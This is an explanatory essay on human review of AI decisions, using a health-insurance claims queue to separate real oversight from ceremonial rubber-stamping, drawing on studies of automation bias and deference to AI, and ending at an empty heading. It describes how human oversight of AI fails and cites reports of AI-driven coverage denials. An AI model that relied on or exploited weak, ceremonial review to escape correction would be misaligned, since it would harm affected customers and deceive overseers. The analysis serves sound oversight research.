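# Ceremonial and real human review of AI decisions, and what each does to trust

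## What does a human reviewer do in an AI workflow, and when is trust in that review warranted?

In human review of AI decisions, a person (the reviewer) checks what an automated system recommends or decides about someone (the affected person), for example on a loan, a welfare payment or an insurance claim. A reviewer who rejects or changes the system's output, rightly or wrongly, overrides it. Governments often make human review compulsory. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report over forty US government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. Companies also report using it. US health insurers, for example, told the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, that they build human oversight into their AI-driven decisions.

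Human review of an AI decision is real when the reviewer can detect a wrong result and change it, and does so when necessary. It is ceremonial when the organisation records a check that could not have changed a wrong result, or in practice never would have. Both kinds can leave the same entry in the file. People who depend on the review mostly see only that entry, or a sentence about it in a letter, so they have little basis for deciding how far to trust it.

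### The claims queue

Health insurance is a useful example because AI is already common there. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reported for regulators in sixteen US states that 86 of 93 health insurers were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. The regulators defined AI broadly, counting generalized linear models, a long-established statistical technique. The uses insurers mentioned included recommending claims for approval and routing claims to human examiners.

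Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a week, and its AI system recommends payment for 800 and denial for 200. It gets 100 claims wrong, recommending payment for 60 that the policy does not cover and denial for 40 that it does.

A careful reviewer overrides 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 60%, and mistakenly overrides 18 of the 900 correct ones, a false-override rate of 2%. That leaves 40 + 18 = 58 wrong results, compared with 100 from the AI alone. A hurried reviewer who overrides five wrong recommendations and no correct ones leaves 95 wrong results. In both cases, the insurer can truthfully tell its customers that a person reviewed every claim.

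### Where the reviewer sits

Both of these reviewers see each claim before the insurer pays or refuses it. Regulators usually mean this position when they speak of a "human in the loop", which Crootof and colleagues define as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a person can matter most at this stage because they can still step in before the output takes effect.

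Several large US insurers maintain that AI never denies care. Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, grants that this is technically true. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, she describes a system that approves simple requests by itself and sends the rest to a clinician. Her employer's interests conflict with the insurers', so she is not a neutral source, but the regulators' figures fit her account. For prior authorization (an insurer's advance permission for a treatment), Humphreys counted 52 companies that reported using AI for approvals in individual plans and only nine that reported using it for denials.

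In the example, a reviewer who sees only the 200 proposed denials can correct at most 40 of the 100 errors. The other 60 are wrong payments, which go out without review. Customers may not mind those much. They might mind that, as Sutter also observes, the reviewer now sees only claims the software has already flagged as doubtful, rather than a random mix. She objects that the technology determines which claims risk denial, but she does not accuse the physicians of bias.

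A person can also watch the whole stream without approving each item, which lawyers call being "on the loop". In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) describe such supervision as more common where the AI is more accurate than people but people can still notice anomalies. A supervisor who samples 50 of the 1,000 claims at random will see about five wrong ones. Correcting those five helps very few customers, but the supervisor can help many more if the wrong denials all concern the same drug and the supervisor has the authority to stop the system.

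Appeals come last, after the customer has already gone without the money. Nobody appeals against a payment, so only the 40 wrongly denied customers have a reason to appeal. If a quarter of them do, the reviewer can correct at most ten errors.

People can also intervene earlier, during the system's design, but taking part does not guarantee influence. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

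### What the reviewer is there for

Human review can serve several purposes besides catching errors. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who add a person to an automated process rarely state what they want that person to do. They distinguish nine roles, which often overlap in one job. The right-hand column gives examples from the claims queue.

| Role | Purpose | What the reviewer might do |
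|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit a general rule to an unusual case, counter bias | Pay a claim that the system misread |
| Resilience | Act as a backstop when the system fails | Halt the queue when a fault leads to the denial of every claim from one hospital |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explain which clause excludes the treatment |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Read the customer's own account and answer it |
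| Accountability | Answer for the result | Sign the denial and defend it if the customer complains |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Appear in the insurer's compliance report |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Hold each denial for a day |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Remain on the payroll |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Take the customer's call and translate the result |

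These roles need different powers. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who gives reasons must understand how the system reached its output, but doesn't need to be able to change it. Crootof and colleagues observe that if the organisation only wants somebody to blame, the reviewer may only need to be present.

A review can succeed at one job while it fails at another. The hurried reviewer with the 5% catch rate might write excellent, clear letters about denials that should never have happened. A reviewer who corrects 60 errors but explains nothing still misses some wrong denials (16 of the 40, if the catch rate is the same for denials as for payments), and those customers don't know what to contest. Crootof and colleagues take an example from earlier legal scholarship of a motor vehicle office clerk who works well as an interface but corrects nothing,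 and can only answer complaints with "that's all the computer will let me do".

Human reviewers may correct some of a system's errors and still miss many. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud, and for a time it sent accusations and began to seize tax refunds and wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The difference suggests that the reviewers helped, although the published figures don't indicate that cases were assigned at random, and one group may have had easier cases. Even so, the 44% error rate shows that a reviewer's involvement was not enough reason to trust an accusation.

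Bias is even harder to correct because the reviewer may share it. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, the Stanford researcher Michelle Mello warns that insurers may train AI on data from a human system that already produces wrongful denials. A reviewer who learned the job in that system will tend to see the AI's mistakes as normal practice.

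Organisations have reasons to blur these purposes. Professionals who want to keep their jobs can present themselves as a check on errors, but Crootof and colleagues object that this hides the alternative of demanding better algorithms. They also suspect, without offering a count, that many humans in the loop today are mostly stand-ins. That suspicion is a fair reason to ask which of the nine jobs any given review actually does.

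### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that the word "trust" covers and that don't always occur together: whether a system deserves trust, whether people perceive that it does, how willing they are to depend on it, and whether they act on that willingness. The first is trustworthiness. For the claims queue, it depends on how the process performs, such as whether it catches 60 errors or five, regardless of what anybody believes. The last is reliance, which is a behaviour.

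People's reliance is a poor guide to their trust. Spillner and colleagues asked 300 online participants to imagine that they worked in a student support office and to predict which of 15 students would drop out. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about four of the students. The trust participants reported afterwards correlated only weakly with how often they had followed the advice. The experiment concerned a decision-maker's trust in an AI system, not a customer's trust in the review, but the gap between reliance and trust is probably at least as wide for customers. Someone who does not appeal against a denial may trust the review, or may be too ill to write the letter.

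*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) gives the most useful definition of trust here. The person who trusts must know that a bad outcome is possible and accept that vulnerability. They must also believe that the other party will keep to a contract, meaning any particular commitment, explicit or implied. The paper is about AI models, but the definition extends naturally to a process that consists of a model, a reviewer and the insurer who employs the reviewer. It may even fit that process better. Some philosophers hold that trust in AI is a conceptual mistake because genuine trust requires somebody with good will or a sense of obligation, and a claims department at least contains such people.

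Jacovi and Miller insist that the contract must be explicit. In the claims queue, an insurer could promise that a person looks at every claim, or that its reviewer will usually notice and pay a claim that was wrongly denied. The hurried reviewer looks at every claim but misses nearly every wrongful denial, which fulfills only the first promise. A customer who hears that promise may understandably believe the second, and this mistake costs the insurer nothing.

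On this account, trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it, which means that the trust would change if the process worked better or worse. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because of its attractive interface. If the model got worse but the interface stayed the same, the user would trust it as much as before, so the trust was unwarranted from the start. Researchers can test this by measuring trust before and after they degrade or improve the system.

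Applied to the claims queue, the test sorts cases like these:

- **Warranted trust.** An outside auditor regularly slips known wrong recommendations (seeded errors) into the queue and publishes how many the reviewers catch. A customer trusts the review because the figure is 60 in 100. If it fell to five, the customer would see that and stop. Jacovi and Miller would add a condition, since trust of this kind is in essence trust in the evaluation: if the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the published figure misleads.
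- **Unwarranted trust.** Another customer trusts the review because the denial letter carries a named reviewer's signature. The insurer then doubles the reviewer's workload and the catch rate collapses. The letters look the same as ever and the customer's trust does not move.
- **Unwarranted distrust.** A third customer has read about the class actions that accuse insurers of using AI to withhold treatment wrongfully, and concludes that the review at this insurer is only a signature. In fact the reviewer here is the careful one and would have reversed the denial on appeal. The customer never appeals and gives up a valid claim.

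Under this definition, the customer's trust in the signature is unwarranted even while the careful reviewer is checking the decisions. The trust happens to be right, but nothing would warn the customer if that changed. Warranted trust therefore differs from what psychologists call calibrated trust. Spillner and colleagues describe calibrated trust as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness, which can occur by luck.

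### What each audience relies on

Each customer relies on the review for a fair result on their own claim. A 60% catch rate is a large improvement over no review, but if it holds for denials as well as payments, a customer whom the AI wrongly marks for denial still has a 40% chance that the denial stands. Customers therefore also depend on the reasons they receive and on a way to challenge the decision. They also care about motive. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in performance from moral trust, which concerns whether the other party is ethical and sincere. Insurance customers have grounds to ask about both. KFF Health News reported that executives at nearly every major US health insurer told Wall Street analysts this year that using AI in coverage decisions would help save the companies money.

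Employees, especially reviewers, have a stake in being treated fairly and taking only their fair share of the blame. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold reviewers responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A reviewer without these becomes what earlier writers called a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system that others designed and bought. In their starkest example, the US Navy destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors, after a confusing new navigation system had let crew members transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and later spent almost half a billion dollars fitting a modified version of the system to its destroyers.

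Regulators rely on the review as a safeguard across the whole queue, so the comparison that matters to them is 58 wrong results against 95. The EDPS warns that a human presence creates unfounded expectations, because both the organisation and the people affected may assume that somebody will inevitably catch any anomaly. It calls oversight "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. How much oversight is enough depends on the stakes. In its later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust arrangements where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter ones elsewhere.

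The same review can deserve one group's trust but not another's. An insurer might reach its 60% catch rate by disciplining reviewers for every error they miss, including errors nobody could have found in the file. The regulator would then be right to trust the review, even though the reviewers would have good reason to distrust their employer.

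## What separates a real intervention from a ceremonial one?

A reviewer can be visible to customers without having any influence, or can decide cases that customers believe a machine decided. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) therefore treats apparent and actual human involvement as separate questions. It counts a human as in the loop when a machine first sorts the cases and a person then has some meaningful influence over what happens in particular ones. The influence can be modest, such as moving a case up the queue. Software designers don't count, because the paper is about effects on specific people. Together, the two questions give four combinations, which the claims queue can illustrate.

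| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to be in the loop | **Manifest humanity.** An examiner reads the claim, decides it and signs the letter. | **Skeuomorphic humanity.** Software decides the claim, and the letter carries an examiner's name. |
| No human appears to be in the loop | **Faux automation.** The insurer's app announces an "instant AI decision" that an examiner typed in. | **Full automation.** Software pays a small dental claim, and the insurer tells the customer that no person took part. |

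A skeuomorph keeps the look or sound of an older object after the function is gone, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no mechanical shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that a human face can make a system easier to use, or bad news easier to bear, but object that it also leads people to expect chances of intervention that don't exist.

A token reviewer is hard to place in this table. Most of the authors' examples of skeuomorphic humanity are machines that pass for people, such as chatbots, whereas a token reviewer is a person who is actually present. The authors anticipate this problem with an example that Crootof and colleagues also use, a motor vehicle clerk who cannot make exceptions. They put the clerk in the skeuomorphic cell, as an ornament on the system's interface.

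That works for the clerk, who can change nothing, but less well for the hurried reviewer from the claims queue, who can override the AI and does so five times a week. She was in the loop for those five customers, but her review made no difference to the other 95 whose claims the AI got wrong. The authors concede in a footnote that both involvement and its appearance come in degrees, which their table doesn't show.

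Whether the process could run without the reviewer also doesn't show whether her review is real. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human who works as a gate, without whom no decision comes out, from one who works as a switch and can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the insurer's software cannot send a letter until the reviewer clicks, she is a gate, however routine the click. She is causally indispensable 1,000 times a week, even if nothing depends on what she thinks. Baum and Laux accept this. Their categories describe only a person's position in the process, and they hold that effective oversight also requires a genuine capacity to intervene.

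In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) define a "real query" as a point in the process where the human's answer can change which outputs are possible. Halting the machine with no output doesn't count, so a screen that offers only "confirm" and "stop" contains no real query. They call this trivial monitoring, though they grant that a stop can matter a great deal for safety. A screen that lets the reviewer turn a denial into a payment does contain a real query. But a careful reviewer and a hurried one may both use that screen, so the software determines only whether a real review is possible, and the rest depends on the person and the job.

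### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identify four conditions a person must meet to do it: causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Removing these conditions one at a time from the careful reviewer, who catches 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, shows what each contributes.

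Without causal power, the reviewer marks the same 60 recommendations as wrong, but her marks go into a log for the software team and the letters go out as drafted, so all 100 errors stand. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of choice a "pseudo-option" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. Causal power also varies in degree. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks interventions in individual decisions, from rejecting an output until new information arrives, to modifying the decision, to changing the rules for future cases. A claims reviewer who can only hold a denial until the hospital sends more records has less power than one who can pay the claim.

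A reviewer with the power to overturn a denial also needs the knowledge to recognise a wrong one. Suppose the AI reads the billing code for a reconstructive operation as the code for a cosmetic one, and nobody has told her that this happens. The denial looks right, so she leaves it. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the task, but this includes knowing the available interventions and their effects. A reviewer who spots the mistake but doesn't realise she is allowed to correct it also fails this condition.

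Self-control means the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. In the claims queue, a reviewer in the last hour of a double shift may have the full file open and the authority to change the result, yet click through denial after denial without taking them in. She would recognise many of the errors if a colleague pointed them out. This condition overlaps with the others, since someone too tired to concentrate soon loses track of what is in the file.

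Finally, the reviewer must want to do the job. Suppose her bonus depends on how much money she saves the insurer. She still overrides 36 of the 60 wrong payments, the same 60% as before, but she lets all 40 wrong denials through, including those she notices. Her overall catch rate of 36% might look respectable in a report, but she helps none of the customers whose claims the AI wrongly denied. A reviewer with bad intentions can also be worse than no reviewer. Sterz and colleagues mention a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

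The list leaves out competence because the conditions already cover it. Being competent means, roughly, knowing what to do and being able to do it. Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On that view, the reviewer with the savings bonus is to blame for the denials she let through, while the reviewer whose marks go into a log is not, even if the insurer prints her name on the letter.

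The definitions are weak because they don't specify how much of each condition is enough. They rely on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", and the stated reason for this vagueness is that a factory robot and an admissions system need different kinds of oversight. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. That is reasonable for a general theory, but without a threshold, an insurer can declare its own reviewers effective enough.

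Real failures also tend to involve several conditions at once. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. According to Chiodo and colleagues, its system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not warn the human operator until 0.2 seconds before. The operator had been given nothing to do for 19 minutes and was allegedly watching a phone. The operator had almost no power to act on such a late warning and had already stopped paying attention. Legal liability nevertheless fell on the operator, not the company.

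### What Wagner and Gaube add

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls a system quasi-automated when it includes a human only as a rubber stamp. He proposes seven criteria for recognising such a system, which cover the reviewer's time, qualifications, legal liability, support, adaption (how far the person must fit the system instead of the reverse), access to information, and agency, meaning authority that the person regularly uses.

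One of Wagner's examples is a border police officer whose computer picks out passengers to search. The officer is free in theory to ignore the suggestion, but Wagner thinks this is very unlikely in practice, partly because the police use each search to test and tune the system. His evidence is thin. It includes conversations with people who know the field and a figure from the EU border agency that guards have about 12 seconds per traveller, which describes ordinary passport checks, not the review of an algorithm's output. The case is more useful as an illustration of how an officer's formal freedom can disappear than as proof that it did.

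*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on Sterz and colleagues and turns the conditions into something an organisation can check. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. For monitoring, the right information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the reviewer must be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

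| What the reviewer needs | Sterz and colleagues | Wagner | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Causal power | Authority, used regularly | Authority and skills; a feasible intervention |
| Enough knowledge | Epistemic access | Information, qualifications, time | Information that is available, noticed and understood |
| Command of their own actions | Self-control | Support for demanding work | Attention, as part of noticing |
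| The will to do it | Fitting intentions | No separate criterion | Willingness, as part of capability |

They agree most on power and knowledge, but they are not all independent. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both the Sterz paper and the Gaube framework, which cites the paper as a foundation. Wagner's list came earlier and from a different group, so the overlap with his criteria is better evidence that these conditions matter.

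Wagner's most distinctive addition is liability. He treats a heavy burden of it as a warning sign, because an organisation may have hired the reviewer mainly to take the blame. This is compatible with Sterz and colleagues' view that an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one, since Wagner also thinks that people with more agency should accept more liability. A reviewer's role should arouse suspicion when it carries much more liability than power.

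Gaube and colleagues make it easier to identify why a reviewer lacked a relevant fact. In the billing-code example, the fact never reached the reviewer. If the file had contained a warning in small print on page nine, the fact would have been available but hard to notice, and the reviewer would have needed a better screen rather than more data. Their idea of feasibility also includes the time and effort needed to act. A reviewer may have full authority to pay a claim but need 40 minutes of paperwork to do it.

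They also judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so meeting the preconditions is not enough. They tried their documentation template in four fields, and in the hiring example it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. This suggests the template helps people find gaps in a written oversight plan, but the trials did not measure whether using it reduced harm.

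### The counterfactual test

An insurer could satisfy every item on these lists as far as anyone can see and still have a reviewer who changes nothing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like control but leave the reviewer without the practical capacity for independent judgement, and recommends that organisations test reviewing power explicitly. A simple version of such a test fits in one question: *had this output been wrong, would the review probably have changed it?*

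A real reviewer would probably have stopped the AI's output if it had been defective. This test applies to every claim, including the 900 a week that the AI gets right, where a good reviewer and one who approves everything act the same. Baum and Laux explain that a watchful reviewer who leaves a correct output alone doesn't affect it, but would have prevented a defective one. The careful reviewer, with a 60% chance of catching a defective output, passes the test, and the hurried reviewer, with a 5% chance, fails. "Probably" only means more likely than not, and one might reasonably want a higher bar for decisions about cancer treatment.

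*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists, which cover items such as whether a stop button exists, with studies of whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them accurately. Only such studies directly test whether a reviewer would change a wrong decision. An organisation chart cannot show this, although a checklist can show that the reviewer would be unable to.

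### Hard cases

Wagner considers it highly likely that a reviewer who only very rarely disagrees with the machine lacks agency. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, makes the stronger claim that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. Baum and Laux's account of watchful non-intervention leaves room for a more charitable reading of such reviewers.

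Whether a lack of overrides is suspicious depends on how many errors have reached the reviewer. Suppose the insurer improves its AI until it makes one error a week, and the reviewer would catch 60% of errors and never override a correct result. She would then override nothing in 40% of weeks, so the insurer can learn very little from one such week. The chance that she overrides nothing for ten weeks is about one in 10,000, so by then suspicion is justified. With the original 100 errors a week, one week without overrides would be enough.

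Sterz and colleagues mention people who override a system to feel needed. Suppose such a reviewer reverses one claim in ten at random. In a week, he corrects 10 errors and reverses 90 correct results, leaving 180 wrong results where the AI alone would have left 100. He also records 100 overrides, more than the careful reviewer's 78, so he looks more independent.

The reviewer who reverses claims at random fails the counterfactual test only because he reverses too few. If he reversed six in ten, he would "probably" change any given error, but he would also change 540 correct results. A real intervention has to happen because the result is wrong, so the test must also check whether the reviewer would have left the output alone if it had been right.

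A reviewer who needs a manager's permission to change a decision lacks causal power on her own, but her review can still be real because the test applies to the whole process, including the manager. If she flags 60 errors and the manager agrees to correct 54, the process passes. The manager may also stop some of the reviewer's 18 mistaken overrides. If the manager agrees to correct only 15 of the errors, the process fails, however good the reviewer is at finding them.

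The process for escalating a decision to the manager therefore needs as much scrutiny as the reviewer does. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, calls for defined escalation triggers, named parties and response times. Response times matter because permission that arrives a month after the operation date is of little use to the patient. The framework also states that oversight depends on the institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override.

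When a reviewer reads carefully but sees only the AI's summary, whether she can make a real intervention depends on the kind of error. If the AI read the surgeon's letter correctly but applied the wrong policy clause, she may well notice. If it misread the letter, the summary will repeat the misreading and the denial will follow logically from it. Careful reading won't reveal that mistake, because everything she knows about the claim comes from the system she is supposed to check. Baum and Laux draw a related distinction between people who form a judgement alongside a machine and people who form it through one, since the value of a human check often depends on the reviewer's independence from the machine.

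So her review is real for some errors and ceremonial for others. Neither her average catch rate nor her obvious diligence would show this. Access to the surgeon's letter would fix part of the problem if she had time to read it.

If the careful reviewer reads 50 of the 1,000 claims at random, she has a 5% chance of seeing any particular wrong denial and a 60% chance of correcting it if she does. The overall chance of correction is therefore 3%, so the review fails badly as a safeguard for the individual customer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same weakness in supervision of aggregate performance, which scales well but detects individual harm late.

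Her review can still improve the system as a whole. If all 40 wrong denials concern the same drug, she has about a 70% chance of catching at least one, and next week's patients may benefit. Baum and Laux classify this kind of periodic review as correcting future behaviour rather than decisions already made, unless the organisation holds its decisions until the review is finished. An insurer that held the week's letters until she had checked her sample could also help this week's patients.

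A reviewer who acts only on appeal can still meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because they count reversing a faulty decision as oversight. For a customer who appeals, the review is real, with a 60% chance of correcting a wrong denial. But if only ten of the 40 wrongly denied customers appeal, the reviewer will correct about six of the 40 denials, or 15%. The insurer can honestly tell all 40 that a person will reconsider their claim if they ask, but not that a person checked the AI's decision before the denial letter went out.

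## Why do human reviews become ceremonial?

An insurer can hire a careful reviewer, give her full authority to change the AI's decisions, and find a year later that she approves almost everything. Some reasons are psychological, because people judge differently once a machine has proposed an answer. Others come from the job, such as how many claims she must finish each day and how much trouble it is to disagree.

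### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it omits. A claims reviewer shows it when she accepts an AI's denial of a claim as cosmetic even though the surgeon's letter says the operation was reconstructive. She also shows it when the AI fails to flag a duplicate bill and she doesn't check for one.

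Agreeing with the AI is usually right. The insurer's system decides about 900 of every 1,000 claims correctly, so a reviewer who always agrees with it is right 90% of the time, with no effort. But the insurer employs her to catch the other 100, and the habit of agreeing makes her miss them.

People can be strongly inclined to accept an AI's answer even when it is wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments in which people solved logic puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer, some of them with a chatbot's help. According to a blog post about the same research, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%. However, they were volunteers solving puzzles, not people hired to check the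 chatbot.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation. They then edited its advice by hand so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of each heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra clue that something was broken.

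The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, so they were catching some of its errors, but worse than physicians who judged the recordings without its advice.

The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so the physicians' 58% accuracy there was also their catch rate. That is close to the careful claims reviewer's 60%, but the physicians had only two possible answers, so someone tossing a coin would have caught half of the errors.

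Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that they had noticed the system becoming less reliable, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in it. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before seeing each piece of advice. The accuracy of these first answers held steady throughout, but the physicians became less confident in them. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

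A real hospital's system would rarely go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. A physician would also normally have a patient to examine and other test results to compare. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often clinicians miss AI errors at work, but it shows that trained people can fail to notice when a system's accuracy collapses.

### Rare errors and lost practice

By the end of that experiment, errors were everywhere, but reviewers usually have to stay alert through long runs of correct outputs because the AI is wrong only occasionally. Research on visual search suggests that rare errors are easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

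If claims review works the same way, a better AI will make the reviewer worse at catching errors. Suppose the insurer cuts the AI's errors from 100 a week to ten, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 60% to 40% because she has stopped expecting to find any. She now corrects only four errors a week, and six get past her instead of 40. Customers are much better off, but almost all of the improvement comes from the software, so an insurer that points to the human check as its main safeguard is mistaken.

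Reviewers are unlikely to solve this by trying harder. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that clinicians' vigilance is too unreliable to depend on, and propose design strategies to support it.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. In claims review, the risk may be greater for new staff, who might never have decided a claim without an AI recommendation.

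Lost skill and growing reliance can reinforce each other. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) says his own research found that people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers. When such a tool later went wrong, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The essay gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Spatola also notes that such a tool will look successful at first because the work goes faster.

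### Strict machines and persuasive explanations

Reviewers may defer to an AI more on some kinds of error than on others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (it deserved 2). The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI had. Each teacher also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were correct, and then gave their own mark.

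When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the correct mark than those who believed it came from a colleague, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The raw averages differ by about 14%. When the original mark was too lenient, the supposed source made no detectable difference.

The AI label was only part of the problem. Even when teachers believed that a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks were 1.4 points away from the correct one on average. Nearly half of the original three-point error remained, although the list practically gave them the answer. Even more error remained when the original mark was too lenient, an average of 1.8 to 1.9 points under either label. It seems that people adjust too little from any number already on the page, and that believing a machine produced it can make this worse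 when the machine is strict.

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests a reason in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers asked teachers for their views of the grader only after they had given their own marks. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they deferred to it because it seemed more able.

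The AI label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups are uncertain, but these results give an employer no reason to assume that the staff most confident with technology will be its best reviewers.

A natural remedy is to have the AI explain its recommendations. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025), 77% of an international panel of experts disagreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explanations. The panellists warned that without explanations, overseers can only rubber-stamp the machine's decisions.

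Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that explanations can also encourage rubber-stamping. In their experiment, 228 people screened 48 entries to a competition for ideas in global health. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 of the screeners were experts, and GPT-4, a large language model, provided the AI advice. One group worked without AI, a second saw the model's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

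Across 3,002 decisions, screeners who saw the AI's advice were 19% more likely to agree with it, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups that saw the advice, with or without rationales, made better decisions than the group that didn't. But adding rationales made screeners more likely to follow the recommendations without further improving their decisions.

A later version of the paper is more critical of explanations. It found that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", cases in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation (reported in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Screeners who read the rationales turned down more ideas that a panel of experts would have advanced. The experts' opinion is an imperfect measure, since nobody yet knows which of these ideas would have worked.

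An earlier account of the experiment had a different emphasis. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) used mouse-tracking data to show that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's rejections on objective criteria overrode it more often, especially when they had a rationale to read. Both accounts could be right if explanations help the people who study them and reassure everyone else. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) provide some separate support for the later, pessimistic account. They also found that written explanations from language models increased reliance on the AI, even when it was wrong, and did not improve accuracy.

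A good explanation has to make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task from scratch. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which checking the AI's summary and explanation of a passage was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. Links to the relevant policy clause and line of the surgeon's letter would probably help a claims reviewer more than three fluent paragraphs on why the claim fails.

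If reviewers defer more readily to an AI's refusals, the careful reviewer's 60 corrections might consist of 42 wrong payments and only 18 of the 40 wrong denials. A wrongly denied customer would then have a 45% chance of a correction. Neither experiment involved insurance, so this is only a possibility for insurers to check.

### Does it help to judge first?

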